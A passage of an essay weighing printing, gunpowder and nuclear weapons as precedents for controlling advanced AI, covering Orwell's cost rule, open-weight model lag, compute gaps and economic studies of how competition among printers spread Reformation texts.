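# Printing, gunpowder and nuclear weapons as precedents for controlling advanced AI

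## Three technologies and the controls that followed them

Printing with movable type, gunpowder artillery and nuclear weapons each gave some people a sudden advantage over others, and institutions that limited or organised that advantage developed afterwards. Western Europe came out of its religious wars with several churches instead of one. Kings and their ministers brought cannon and fortresses under central governments. The nuclear powers came to rely on both mutual threat and treaties with inspections. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) take hope from this record, reasoning that societies found ways to govern earlier technologies after the fact and may do the same with AI.

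In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025), an engineer at Ontario Tech University, makes the general claim that past "disruptive shifts eventually became governable through new norms and institutions". Makrehchi supports this with a table of upheavals from the invention of writing to the internet. The table includes printing, which Makrehchi says took decades to govern, and nuclear weapons, under which ordinary life continued with the help of deterrence and treaties, but it omits gunpowder. Makrehchi expects AI to be governable in its typical effects, though its rare, extreme ones may not be. Schlott (2026) is more optimistic in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a November 2026 commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Schlott calls history "a helpful guide" and takes its lesson to be that technology makes lives better.

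A *power asymmetry* is a lasting gap between those who hold a technology and those who do not, large enough to let the holders impose their will. A company that sells a better engine for a year does not have one, because its rivals catch up and nobody has to obey it in the meantime. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describes a "strategic monopoly" on power, in which AI gives one state such a lead that it decides the fate of its rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. It also describes a lesser condition, "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. Either would be a power asymmetry if it lasted.

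A *secondary control system* is an institution or balance that arises after a technology is in use and limits what its holders do with it, without abolishing it. The phrase is a working label rather than a historian's term. Driving licences and speed limits are an everyday example, since they came after the car and still let people drive. The system need not be designed, so a standoff between armed rivals counts as well as an inspectorate, and it can be harsh on the people who live under it.

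*Transfer* is the claim that a particular control that worked before would also work for AI, by the same mechanism. This is a stronger position than hoping that some control will turn up.

### Bacon's three inventions

The habit of grouping such inventions is old. In 1620 the English philosopher Francis Bacon wrote in the *Novum Organum*, his book on how to study nature, that three discoveries unknown to the ancients had "changed the whole face and state of things throughout the world": printing in literature, gunpowder in warfare and the magnetic compass in navigation. He thought that no empire, sect or star had had more influence on human affairs.

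Lists of three great modern inventions had already been common in Europe for much of the sixteenth century, with printing and firearms at first described as German achievements. From the 1530s, Portuguese sailors and Spanish missionaries spread the news that China had possessed all three for centuries.

Bacon cared less than modern readers do about who gains power over whom. The *Novum Organum* ranks extending one's own power at home as the lowest ambition, extending one's country's power over other countries as the next, and extending humanity's power over nature as the noblest. Bacon valued inventions as a means to the noblest ambition. He answered the objection that people might put discoveries to wicked uses by asserting that if humanity has the power, "the exercise thereof will be governed by sound reason and true religion". This is an early form of the claim that control follows invention,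 though Bacon named no mechanism for it. The book appeared two years into the Thirty Years' War, in which armies used cannon and propagandists used print.

Elizabeth Eisenstein, the historian who did most to establish the idea that printing revolutionised western society, placed the passage at the head of the article in which she announced her thesis, as Kohl recalls in *The World of Early Printing and Vassar College*. A University of Oregon teaching page, *Was there a media revolution in fifteenth-century Europe?*, quotes the same lines and uses its title as a question for students, because historians still disagree about the answer.

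Nuclear weapons joined the list of world-changing inventions after 1945. The compass, which helped open the oceans to European fleets, fits a comparison about control less well because it is hard to name an institution that arose to limit its use.

### Movable type, cannon and the bomb

Parts of Asia had printing centuries before Europe did, as Hachette Learning's *The printing press* notes. Chinese printers mainly used carved wooden blocks, and the oldest dated book printed this way is from 868. The artisan Bi Sheng made movable type out of ceramic in the eleventh century, and Korean printers were using metal type by 1377. Printing changed in Europe around 1450, when Johannes Gutenberg, a goldsmith in the German city of Mainz, began to print with movable metal type. The printer casts each letter separately, arranges the letters into a page, inks them, presses paper against them once for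 each copy, and then takes the page apart to reuse the letters.

Gutenberg went bankrupt in the 1450s, and so did the bank that foreclosed on his printing business. The historian Ada Palmer explains in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird* that paper was still expensive and a printer had to pay for a whole batch up front.

Printing spread all the same. According to Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era*, every major European city had presses within half a century, and they had produced more books than scribes had in the previous thousand years. In an essay for Microsoft (2023), Palmer traces the change from bulky Bibles in 1450 to pocket books forty years later and networks of news riders and pamphleteers twenty years after that. In 1517 Martin Luther, a German friar and professor, attacked the Catholic Church's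 sale of indulgences (remissions of punishment for sin) in his Ninety-Five Theses, which were in print in London seventeen days after he released them in Wittenberg. People then alive could remember expert scribes taking six months to copy a single book. Luther's protest opened the Reformation, the division of western Christianity into Catholic and Protestant churches.

Gunpowder too came from China, where alchemists discovered it in the ninth century while looking for an elixir of immortality. Chinese soldiers had guns by the thirteenth century. Recipes for gunpowder had reached Europe by 1267, and cannon appeared there early in the fourteenth century, but the first ones did little damage to castles. From about 1400 European gunmakers built cannon heavy enough to break stone walls. High walls had been the main protection for nobles and towns that defied a king, because with full stores they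 could sit out a siege until the attackers ran short of food or money. In 1453 Ottoman guns helped to breach the walls of Constantinople, which had withstood attackers for most of a thousand years. In 1494 a French army hauled mobile bronze cannon into Italy and quickly took strongholds there.

Military engineers, especially Italians, responded with a new kind of fortress. They built low, thick walls backed with earth, which absorbs shot that would shatter bare masonry. They added corner bastions, angular platforms that jut out from the wall so that the defenders' cannon can sweep the ground in front of every stretch of it. Sieges became slow again and very expensive. Few noblemen could pay for the extra guns and men that an attacker now needed, or for the miles of earth and brick that a defender needed.

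The atomic bomb went from discovery to use much faster. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. Each split, or fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split more atoms. In a large enough mass of the right material, this chain reaction causes an explosion. The material is hard to get, because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either requires large industrial facilities. The United States built these facilities in the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime programme. It tested a bomb in July 1945 and destroyed the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. It was the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

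In those four years governments seriously discussed giving the technology up. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) recounts the best-known attempt, the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. The plan would have given an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it. The controls that took hold were deterrence, in which each side refrains from attack for fear of retaliation, and a set of treaties with *verification*, the measures each party uses to check that the others are complying.

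Those treaties have weakened. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports both failures and describes nuclear-armed states as investing in deterrence instead of cooperation.

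| Date | Technology | Event |
|---|---|---|
| c. 1400 | Gunpowder | European armies begin to use guns that can break stone walls |
| c. 1450 | Printing | Gutenberg prints with movable metal type in Mainz |
| 1453 | Gunpowder | Ottoman cannon help to breach the walls of Constantinople |
| 1517 | Printing | Luther's theses start the Reformation |
| c. 1530 | Gunpowder | Bastioned fortresses begin to spread from Italy across Europe |
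| 1648 | Printing | The Peace of Westphalia gives Calvinists legal standing beside Catholics and Lutherans in the Holy Roman Empire |
| 1689 | Gunpowder | England's Bill of Rights bars the Crown from raising taxes, or keeping an army in peacetime, without Parliament's consent |
| 1695 | Printing | England's Parliament lets *prior licensing* lapse, the rule that an authority must approve a text before anyone may publish it |
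| 1938 | Nuclear | Chemists in Berlin discover fission |
| 1945 | Nuclear | The United States tests the bomb and uses it twice |
| 1949 | Nuclear | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb |
| 1957 | Nuclear | The International Atomic Energy Agency begins work |
| 1970 | Nuclear | The Non-Proliferation Treaty enters into force |
| 2026 | Nuclear | New START expires without a successor |

The delays differ widely. Press licensing in England ended about 245 years after Gutenberg's first printing, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 25 years after the first bomb. These figures depend on the end points chosen, since none of these controls was established in a single day.

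### Where the power went

Printing dispersed power that the Catholic Church had held. Before the Reformation, the Church had the last word on doctrine across western Europe and could usually isolate a dissenter whose writings existed in a few dozen handwritten copies. It could not do the same to an author whose work was being printed in many towns under many rulers. The eventual result was *pluralism*, in which several religious, political or intellectual authorities coexist and none can silence the others. Much of the control in this case came from so many people having the technology.

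With gunpowder, almost the opposite happened. The centralised state subdued private armies and defiant towns because it had the *state capacity* (the ability to collect taxes, administer territory and enforce rules) to pay for guns and fortresses. A French villager in 1700 had less to fear from the local lord's soldiers than an ancestor in 1400, but lived under a much stronger king. The state's control was itself a concentration of power that needed restraints, and the English Bill of Rights was an early one.

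Nuclear controls left the weapons in the hands of a few states, of which there are nine today. Deterrence restrains these states in their dealings with one another, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits most other countries to not acquiring nuclear weapons. A country with neither a bomb nor a nuclear-armed ally still faces the original asymmetry between states that have the weapons and states that don't. It relies on the treaty's promises and on the nuclear powers' caution about each other.

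The prediction that AI will be controlled in some way is therefore not very informative. It would be correct if capable AI were in so many hands that nobody could dominate, if a single government had taken charge of all of it, or if a few rivals held each other in check while everyone else had no part in it. George Orwell's rule that cheap weapons favour ordinary people and expensive ones favour states is one explanation of why printing, gunpowder and nuclear weapons led to different outcomes, though critics object that three hand-picked cases prove little about a fourth.

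### Advanced AI and the search for precedents

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable current general-purpose models and the stronger ones that developers expect to build next. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing software or helping to design a drug. Its developer trains it on large amounts of data with a great deal of *compute*, which means both the quantity of calculation and the chips that supply it. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release the file as an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download, run and alter. Makrehchi sees the sharpest contrast with nuclear technology here, because fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while a model costs little to distribute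 once its weights are out.

Hatz also defines two terms for possible future developments: artificial general intelligence is AI with human-level cognitive abilities, and superintelligence is intelligence beyond that of humans. The International AI Safety Report, which over 100 experts prepared under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers more immediate concerns. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), its second edition covers the capabilities and emerging risks of general-purpose AI and the state of the safeguards against those risks.

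Nobody has yet governed a technology like advanced AI, so people look for familiar cases to reason from. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and found that many do not depend on a close resemblance between the two. Some borrow a vocabulary for strategic rivalry, some draw warnings from failed schemes, and others use the boldness of the Baruch Plan to reopen discussion of large proposals.

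The Brookings essay compares AI to the printing press because both "redistribute power". In *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, the book historian Drimmer (2025) regards the claim in the title as a slogan that promoters of AI repeat in place of history. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), prefer to class AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies, rather than with a separate, superintelligent species.

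Governments hear the nuclear comparison most often from security specialists. In September 2026 a group of American and Chinese experts, whose dialogue helps inform official talks, asked both governments to prepare for cases in which AI disrupts the command of nuclear forces or carries out a military cyberattack. Either government might then have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported the proposal on 17 September. Twelve days later Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warned that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy.

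## How cost and access decide who gains power

George Orwell's *You and the Atom Bomb* appeared in the British weekly *Tribune* on 19 October 1945, ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. Orwell thought the newspapers had neglected the most urgent question about atomic bombs: "How difficult are these things to manufacture?" He reasoned that a bomb anybody could build would have made small states the equals of great ones and weakened every government's power over its citizens. But he gathered from President Truman's remarks that only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort, and concluded that the bomb would strengthen the states that were already strongest.

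Orwell thought that, with some exceptions, an age whose dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tends towards despotism, while a cheap and simple weapon gives ordinary people a chance. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. He added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

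One can test the rule by splitting "expensive or difficult" into four factors that leave some trace in historical records: the cost of entry, the scarcity of materials, the ease of copying and the skill needed. The rule predicts that a few independent holders will have power over everyone else when entry is expensive, materials are scarce, copying is hard and skill is rare, and that there will be many holders, none able to dominate easily, when all four conditions are reversed. An expensive weapon that spread widely would count against the rule, as would a cheap one that did not change who held power.

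### Presses, fortresses and muskets

Cost and access mattered for printing too, although it was not a weapon. *The Culture of Venetian Print*, from the New York Academy of Medicine, describes a baker in Padua who in 1474 was selling a fully equipped press, type included, among a lot of bric-a-brac for 100 lire, or about 16 ducats. It adds that a print shop in Venice cost much less to set up than a glass furnace or a silk-weaving business. Presses stayed cheap. When the Antwerp printer Christophe Plantin died in 1589, his ten presses were worth 50 florins each, which *The Golden Compasses* (Voet, 1969) puts at roughly a third of a pressman's yearly wage. Plantin's type and paper cost him far more than his presses.

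Printing skills also spread easily, because newly trained printers spent about five years moving from town to town and working under different masters. Law could still have kept the trade small. In 1469 the Venetian government granted a monopoly to Johannes de Spira, a printer from the Rhineland, but he died that year and the monopoly seems to have lapsed. By 1500 the city had about 150 presses. Printing spread, as its low costs would predict, and book prices fell as it did, but a single decree might have delayed this.

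Fortifications were far more expensive than presses. Pepper (2000) reports in *Sword and Spade* that the first of the large new bastions planned for Rome cost 40,000 scudi in the 1540s. Ducats and scudi were gold coins of broadly similar value, so even allowing for seventy years of inflation, one bastion cost as much as well over a thousand of the Padua baker's presses. The estimate for the full ring of 18 was 450,000 scudi, or 25,000 each. That was much less than the first had cost, but the papacy still abandoned the plan. The small republic of Lucca took from 1513 to 1650 to modernise its walls. Pessina, writing on Siena's military organisation, notes that historians have treated that republic, which fell in 1555, as a leading example of a second-rank state that helped to ruin itself by building modern fortifications.

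Attackers also needed a lot of money. The Ottomans fired some 5,000 shots at Constantinople in 1453, using about 55,000 pounds of gunpowder, according to *Collections*, a historian's series on fortification (Devereaux, 2021). Devereaux describes a feedback loop in which states that consolidated could afford larger siege trains, though he warns that European states had other reasons to consolidate between 1450 and 1550. The cost of war also drove rulers to tax. Orwell's condition about an "answer" matters here too, because many Chinese city walls already had thick cores of rammed earth, which made them much less vulnerable to the same guns than Europe's tall, thin castle walls.

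Hand-held guns lead to the opposite prediction. The flintlock musket was simple enough to produce almost anywhere, and Orwell thought it made the American and French revolutions possible. He thought the later breech-loading rifle, which was cheap and easy to smuggle, let Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans fight for their independence. Gunpowder therefore supports both predictions, because artillery was expensive and muskets were cheap, and Orwell offered no way to tell in advance which of two weapons will dominate.

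Muskets also favored democracy less than Orwell suggests. French kings armed their infantry with flintlocks for most of the eighteenth century and stayed in power until 1789. The American rebels won the decisive siege of Yorktown in 1781 with the help of French siege guns and a French fleet. Cheap weapons make it possible to start a revolt, but a government can buy tens of thousands of them and pay soldiers to carry them.

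### The bomb and Orwell's forecast

The atomic bomb was the clearest case of an expensive weapon. The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945) put its cost at $2 billion (roughly $35 billion in today's money), or nine days of war spending. The United States could therefore easily afford it, but most countries could not have attempted it.

Orwell expected two or three "monstrous super-states" to own the atomic bomb and divide the world between them. Because they could not conquer one another, they would tacitly agree never to use the bomb against each other and would threaten only people who could not retaliate. Large wars would end, but there would be a permanent "cold war", and oppressed peoples would lose all power to revolt.

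Much of this came true. The Soviet Union had the bomb within four years, the superpowers never fought an open war with each other, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, counting South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal around 1990. That is more than the three or four Orwell thought capable of building them, but very few out of almost two hundred.

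Cost only partly explains why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Pakistan and North Korea built them despite being poor, while Germany and Japan had the money and industry to build them but did not. The high cost rules some countries out, but many of the others must have held back because of alliances, treaties and fear.

Orwell was least accurate about subject peoples. Britain and France lost their empires despite acquiring the bomb, and Vietnamese and Afghan guerrillas outlasted the armies of nuclear superpowers. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) points out that he also failed to consider what would happen when a super-state collapsed, as the Soviet Union did in 1991. The bomb also did not bring despotism to the United States, Britain or France. The rule is more accurate about how many states hold a weapon than about how they treat their citizens.

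### AI is expensive to make and cheap to copy

Makrehchi expects the production of AI to be concentrated and its use to be democratised, and the difference between the costs of training and copying a model explains why. Training a leading model takes a very large data centre. Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, runs one at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that has cost an estimated $6.4 billion so far, according to *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of such sites. Once a model is trained, another copy costs little more than the storage and the download.

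| Technology | Cost of entry | Materials | Copying | Skill | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print shop | 16 ducats for a press, then type and paper | Common | Easy | A few years' training | Dispersal |
| Bastioned fortress | 40,000 scudi for one bastion | Common, in huge quantities | Slow | Specialist engineers | Concentration |
| Musket | Low | Common | Possible almost anywhere | Low | Dispersal |
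| Atomic bomb | $2 billion for the first | Very scarce | Hard | Very high | Concentration |
| Training a leading AI model | Billions of dollars for a data centre | Scarce chips | Hard, though rivals can learn from its outputs | Very high | Concentration |
| Running an open-weight model | Thousands of dollars for a business | Chips to own or rent | Almost free | Moderate | Dispersal |

American companies already take advantage of cheap AI models. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models in the American economy. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the home-rental company Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model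 families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid the Chinese developers anything for the models.

The models are free, so spending figures are a poor measure of how far they have spread. Users can also rename them. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only when an independent developer recognised the original. The committees chose these companies to investigate, so the cases show how the models spread but not how common such cases are.

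### How far behind the copies are

The best models are closed, meaning that their developers do not release the weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open-weight models trail them by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several flagship open releases since 2024 had lagged by roughly two to six months at launch, so the gap is not new, and it is not obviously closing.

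Other measures of the lag are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and put the lag at about 4.4 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag, six to seven months, for hacking ability. All these figures may understate the lag behind the true frontier, because laboratories can have stronger unreleased models.

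A lag of months is short for keeping a dangerous capability out of circulation. According to the House committees, an American developer found in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. The developer of Mythos Preview, an American model, had judged it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees add that users can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

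### The compute gap

The difference in computing power is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count the cooling units on Horinger's roofs. From these they estimated how much power the buildings could use, and then how many chips they held. They estimated that the site had the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Two other Chinese sites probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

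Comparing single sites exaggerates the gap between the United States and China. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) counted data centres of every kind and found 56 gigawatts of capacity in the United States and more than 24 in China. But those totals measure electricity, not how much computation each watt produces. Huawei's main chip does about three-quarters as much computation as Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's newer chips do two and a half times as much as the H100.

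Chips are what holds China back, and they are also a natural thing for inspectors to count. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per unit of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine over the same period.

### What would tip the balance

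The best evidence for dispersal is that American companies have much bigger data centres than their Chinese rivals, yet their models are only about three months ahead of the best Chinese open model in capability. Dispersal is also hard to undo, because a business that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the developer later decides.

Developers that are behind also have a motive to keep releasing models. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, thinks China spreads open models because American firms dominate the frontier (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fear among the leaders' backers that open models will stay good enough, at a fraction of the cost, to turn AI models into a commodity. That would destroy the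 leaders' profit margins and could leave them with less to spend on the next model.

Every open-weight model exists because somebody paid to train it and then gave it away. The House committees report that leading Chinese developers run at a heavy loss with state support, and that some now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They add that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The committees also cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and replicate their capabilities. If that is how they stay within three months of the leaders, better security at American laboratories could widen the gap. If the releases stopped, existing copies would keep working but fall further behind with each new closed model.

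Governments can spread access to advanced AI or concentrate it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Those exports would let more companies train leading models, though mainly large ones in a second powerful state. A ban on open weights would concentrate the use of AI models as well as their production. Mozilla reports that Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

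Compute also matters after training. An organisation that can run fourteen times as many copies of a model as another has an advantage over it, just as a king had an advantage over a rebellious village even when both had muskets. This favours the concentration of power wherever results depend on the amount of work done, as in research or searching software for flaws. Where one competent copy is enough, as it may be for a small firm's accounts or a criminal's attack on an unpatched server, a three-month-old model will usually do.

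Each advance in AI now reaches open-weight users within a few months, though the leading developers stay ahead. If their models greatly speed up the design of successors, a three-month lead would mean a much larger difference in ability. That could give the leaders a power advantage over everyone else, even if anyone could still download models from a few months earlier for free.

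## How competition among printers spread dissent

A press was cheap, but type and paper were not, and about four in ten of Europe's printing cities had only one printing firm in 1500. The share was almost the same in 1575. Economists can use this variation in competition to test whether the press by itself weakened the Catholic Church's control over doctrine, or did so mainly where printers competed.

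Jeremiah Dittmar, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Skipper Seabold, a data scientist, did much of the research on how competition among printers spread dissent. In *New media and competition* (2019), they conclude that competition affected what printers published, which in turn affected how cities developed. In their account, a new firm enters a city, book prices fall, printers look for something different to sell, unorthodox writers find a publisher, and the city changes its laws. The evidence is good for the early steps and weaker for the change in laws.

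### New firms and falling prices

*New Media and Market Structure* (Dittmar and Seabold 2017), a long draft of the same study, describes printing as a local business. Books were heavy to cart and could be ruined by water, so printers usually reprinted a popular work in the next city instead of shipping copies there. In the mid-sixteenth century, a full set of printing equipment cost four to ten years of a skilled worker's wages.

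Firms that had invested heavily tried to keep rivals out. In 1480 Nicholas Jenson and Johannes de Colonia, who had produced a third of Venice's publications in the 1470s, formed a syndicate with several smaller printers. Both men died within a year, and the syndicate dissolved.

When another printing firm entered a city, book prices there fell by 25%, Dittmar and Seabold report in a summary for the LSE. Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019) reports that the fall came within a decade. Prices fell further where the new firm ended a monopoly.

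Book prices also fell across Europe as a whole, by 2.4% a year for over a century after Gutenberg, or by 1.7% after allowing for changes in content and in features such as illustrations. At 1.7% a year, a book that cost 100 pence would cost about 18 pence a century later. Prices falling at that rate take almost 17 years to drop by a quarter, which is as much as a single new competitor lowered them in a city. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* also finds that prices dropped steeply after the invention of printing, but finds the longer trend too ambiguous to be sure that printing broke with it.

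### Printers' deaths as chance events

Rich or well-educated cities might attract more printers and be more interested in new ideas. Differences in dissent between cities with many printers and cities with few could then be due to wealth or schooling rather than competition. Economists deal with this by looking for an *instrument*, something that changes the suspected cause but can affect the outcome only through that cause.

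Dittmar and Seabold use the deaths of working printers as an instrument for competition. When a master printer died was largely a matter of chance, but the death opened the local market. Heirs and widows seldom had the same skills and contacts, partnerships lapsed, and the surviving partners often went to court over unsold stock. In *New media, competition and growth*, Dittmar followed more than 7,000 firms in over 300 cities and found that a death greatly reduced the output of the printer's own firm, but new firms moved into the city and competition there stayed higher.

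The draft uses a catalogue of every known book and pamphlet printed in Europe between 1454 and 1600, more than 295,000 from over 200 cities. In a simple comparison of years within the same city and decade, each additional printing firm was associated with about three more publications a year. When Dittmar and Seabold used only changes in the number of firms that followed printers' deaths, the estimate was between 3.6 and 6.9 more publications a year.

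They also ran the test on manuals of arithmetic and bookkeeping for merchants, which contained no heresy. The death of a printer who produced such manuals brought in others who also printed them and raised the city's output of them, while the deaths of other printers made little difference. This suggests that competition affected which subjects printers covered as well as how much they printed.

A printer's death could still be an invalid instrument for competition if it affected publishing in some other way, for instance because a younger and more radical generation took over the business. Dittmar and Seabold checked for this and found that the ages of the firms did not explain the results.

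### How Luther found publishers

Printers who could not profitably cut their prices any further tried to sell something their rivals did not have. After 1517 this was often Luther's work. In Basel, where printers had specialised in scholarly Latin for the university, Adam Petri cornered the local market in Protestant works. In many shops, religious conviction had little influence on what was printed. Johann Schott printed a successful book by Luther in 1520 and was printing the pope's condemnation of him a few weeks later. All five of Strasbourg's major firms printed Protestant works, including one run by a committed Catholic.

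A city's only printer had more reason to be careful about printing dissent than printers with competitors did. City councils were at first hostile to the reformers, and they were also valuable customers who ordered proclamations and official forms. If the only printer offended the council, the council could invite a second one. In cities with several printers, one usually had the council's business, and the known city printers were not among the early publishers of the Reformation. Their competitors had no council contract to lose by printing the reformers' work.

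To measure the result, Dittmar and Seabold had to sort thousands of religious works by denomination. They started with 459 authors whose religion was known and recorded which phrases were typical of Protestant and Catholic titles. For example, "Sermon on the" suggested a Protestant author, and "sacrament of the altar" a Catholic one. This method identified an author's religion correctly 86% of the time, and they used it to classify the remaining authors.

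Dittmar and Seabold then compared 191 German-speaking cities by the number of printers each had in the decade before Luther's protest, before anyone could have opened a press to print his work. Cities with at least two firms produced about 265 more Protestant publications between 1518 and 1554 than cities in the same region with one firm, and hardly any more Catholic ones. But when they used printers' deaths as an instrument for competition, an extra firm raised Catholic output by about 56 publications and Protestant output by about 134. Competition therefore helped the Church's defenders publish too, though its critics seem to have gained more.

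A city with one printer was also much more likely than a city with none to produce at least 25 Protestant works. A second printer made more difference than the first to whether a city produced at least 50.

### From pamphlets to city laws

Few people could read, perhaps no more than 30% even in the most sophisticated towns. Pamphlets of about eight pages first reached preachers and other educated people, who read them aloud and preached on them. In Zurich a printer and his workers broke the Lenten fast in front of the pastor Huldrych Zwingli, and the authorities arrested them. Zwingli defended them in a sermon, which circulated as a pamphlet and started a public debate.

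German cities began passing Reformation laws in 1521, which changed church services, set up public schools and expanded poor relief. The order of events fits the theory, because Protestant printing surged in 1518 and the Protestant share of printing rose before a city changed its laws. Cities that printed more Protestant works between 1518 and 1521 were also more likely to pass a law by 1554. An increase of one standard deviation in output was associated with a 6 to 9 percentage point higher chance of passing one.

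The link between competition and the reform laws is hard to confirm using printers' deaths. The deaths predict reform across Germany as a whole, but the result is not statistically significant in comparisons between cities in the same region, partly because few printers died in any one region in those years. Dittmar and Seabold acknowledge this but still think competition had a causal effect on the laws.

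*Adopting a new religion* (2017) offers a rival explanation, that the decisions of local lords mattered more than access to Protestant ideas. The emperor might have punished a territory that converted, so a lord ran less risk if a powerful neighbour had already converted. Reform would then spread from one territory to the next even if everyone had read the same pamphlets. However, *Media, markets and institutional change* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2015) found that competition among printers made the most difference in cities with the least legal independence from their lords. That is hard to explain if only the lords' calculations mattered, so both influences were probably at work.

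Paul Starr, a sociologist at Princeton, told Axios that the research misses "the political and cultural context", including censorship, guilds and literacy. The criticism is partly unfair, since printing lay outside the guild system in most places and the research tries to separate competition from conditions such as literacy by using chance deaths. But Starr is right that one more printer could have had a different effect under a different legal system. The number of firms also does not show what cities did with their new freedom. Cities that adopted the Reformation usually stripped the Catholic clergy of their privileges, so the result was variety between cities more than tolerance within them.

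### Did the press itself make cities Protestant?

In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), the economist Jared Rubin estimates that having any press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

In the raw figures from Rubin's 2012 draft, cities with presses were if anything slightly less likely to become Protestant. Larger cities were more likely to have a press but, other things being equal, less likely to become Protestant. After Rubin controlled for size, location, universities, bishops and political status, a press added 11 percentage points to a city's chance of being Protestant by 1600, but had no clear effect by 1530. The rest of the estimate depends on using a city's distance from Mainz as an instrument for having a press.

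Gutenberg's assistants and partners carried the trade outwards from Mainz, and for decades only a small circle knew which alloys made good type. Cities near Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press early. Using distance from Mainz as an instrument raises the estimated effect by 1600 from 11 points to 29. Rubin suggests this is because the Church was one of the printers' best early customers, so presses often went to places where it was strong and reform was hard. If so, a simple comparison of cities with and without presses would understate the effect of printing.

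The instrument works only if being close to Mainz affected whether a city became Protestant solely through printing. There are reasons to doubt this. Mainz is only about 250 miles from Luther's Wittenberg, and it lay in a part of Germany divided among many small authorities. Its archbishop had also sponsored the sale of indulgences that Luther attacked. Rubin allowed for distance from Wittenberg and Zurich and for regional differences, and found that closeness to Mainz did not predict which cities had bishops or governed themselves. VoxEU's *Information technology and economic change* notes that it did not predict how fast cities grew before printing either. These checks support the assumption, but no test can rule out every other way that closeness to Mainz might have mattered.

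The estimates also varied widely between drafts, from 19 points in Rubin's January 2011 draft to 57 in the June draft, but the two drafts cover different dates and measure access to printing differently.

| Draft | Area | Access to printing by 1500 | Protestant by | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, January 2011 | Holy Roman Empire | Press in the city | 1560 | 19 |
| Rubin, June 2011 | Holy Roman Empire | Press within ten miles | 1600 | 57 |
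| Rubin, May 2012 | Western and central Europe | Press in the city | 1530 | 52 |
| Rubin, May 2012 | Western and central Europe | Press in the city | 1560 | 44 |
| Rubin, May 2012 | Western and central Europe | Press in the city | 1600 | 29 |

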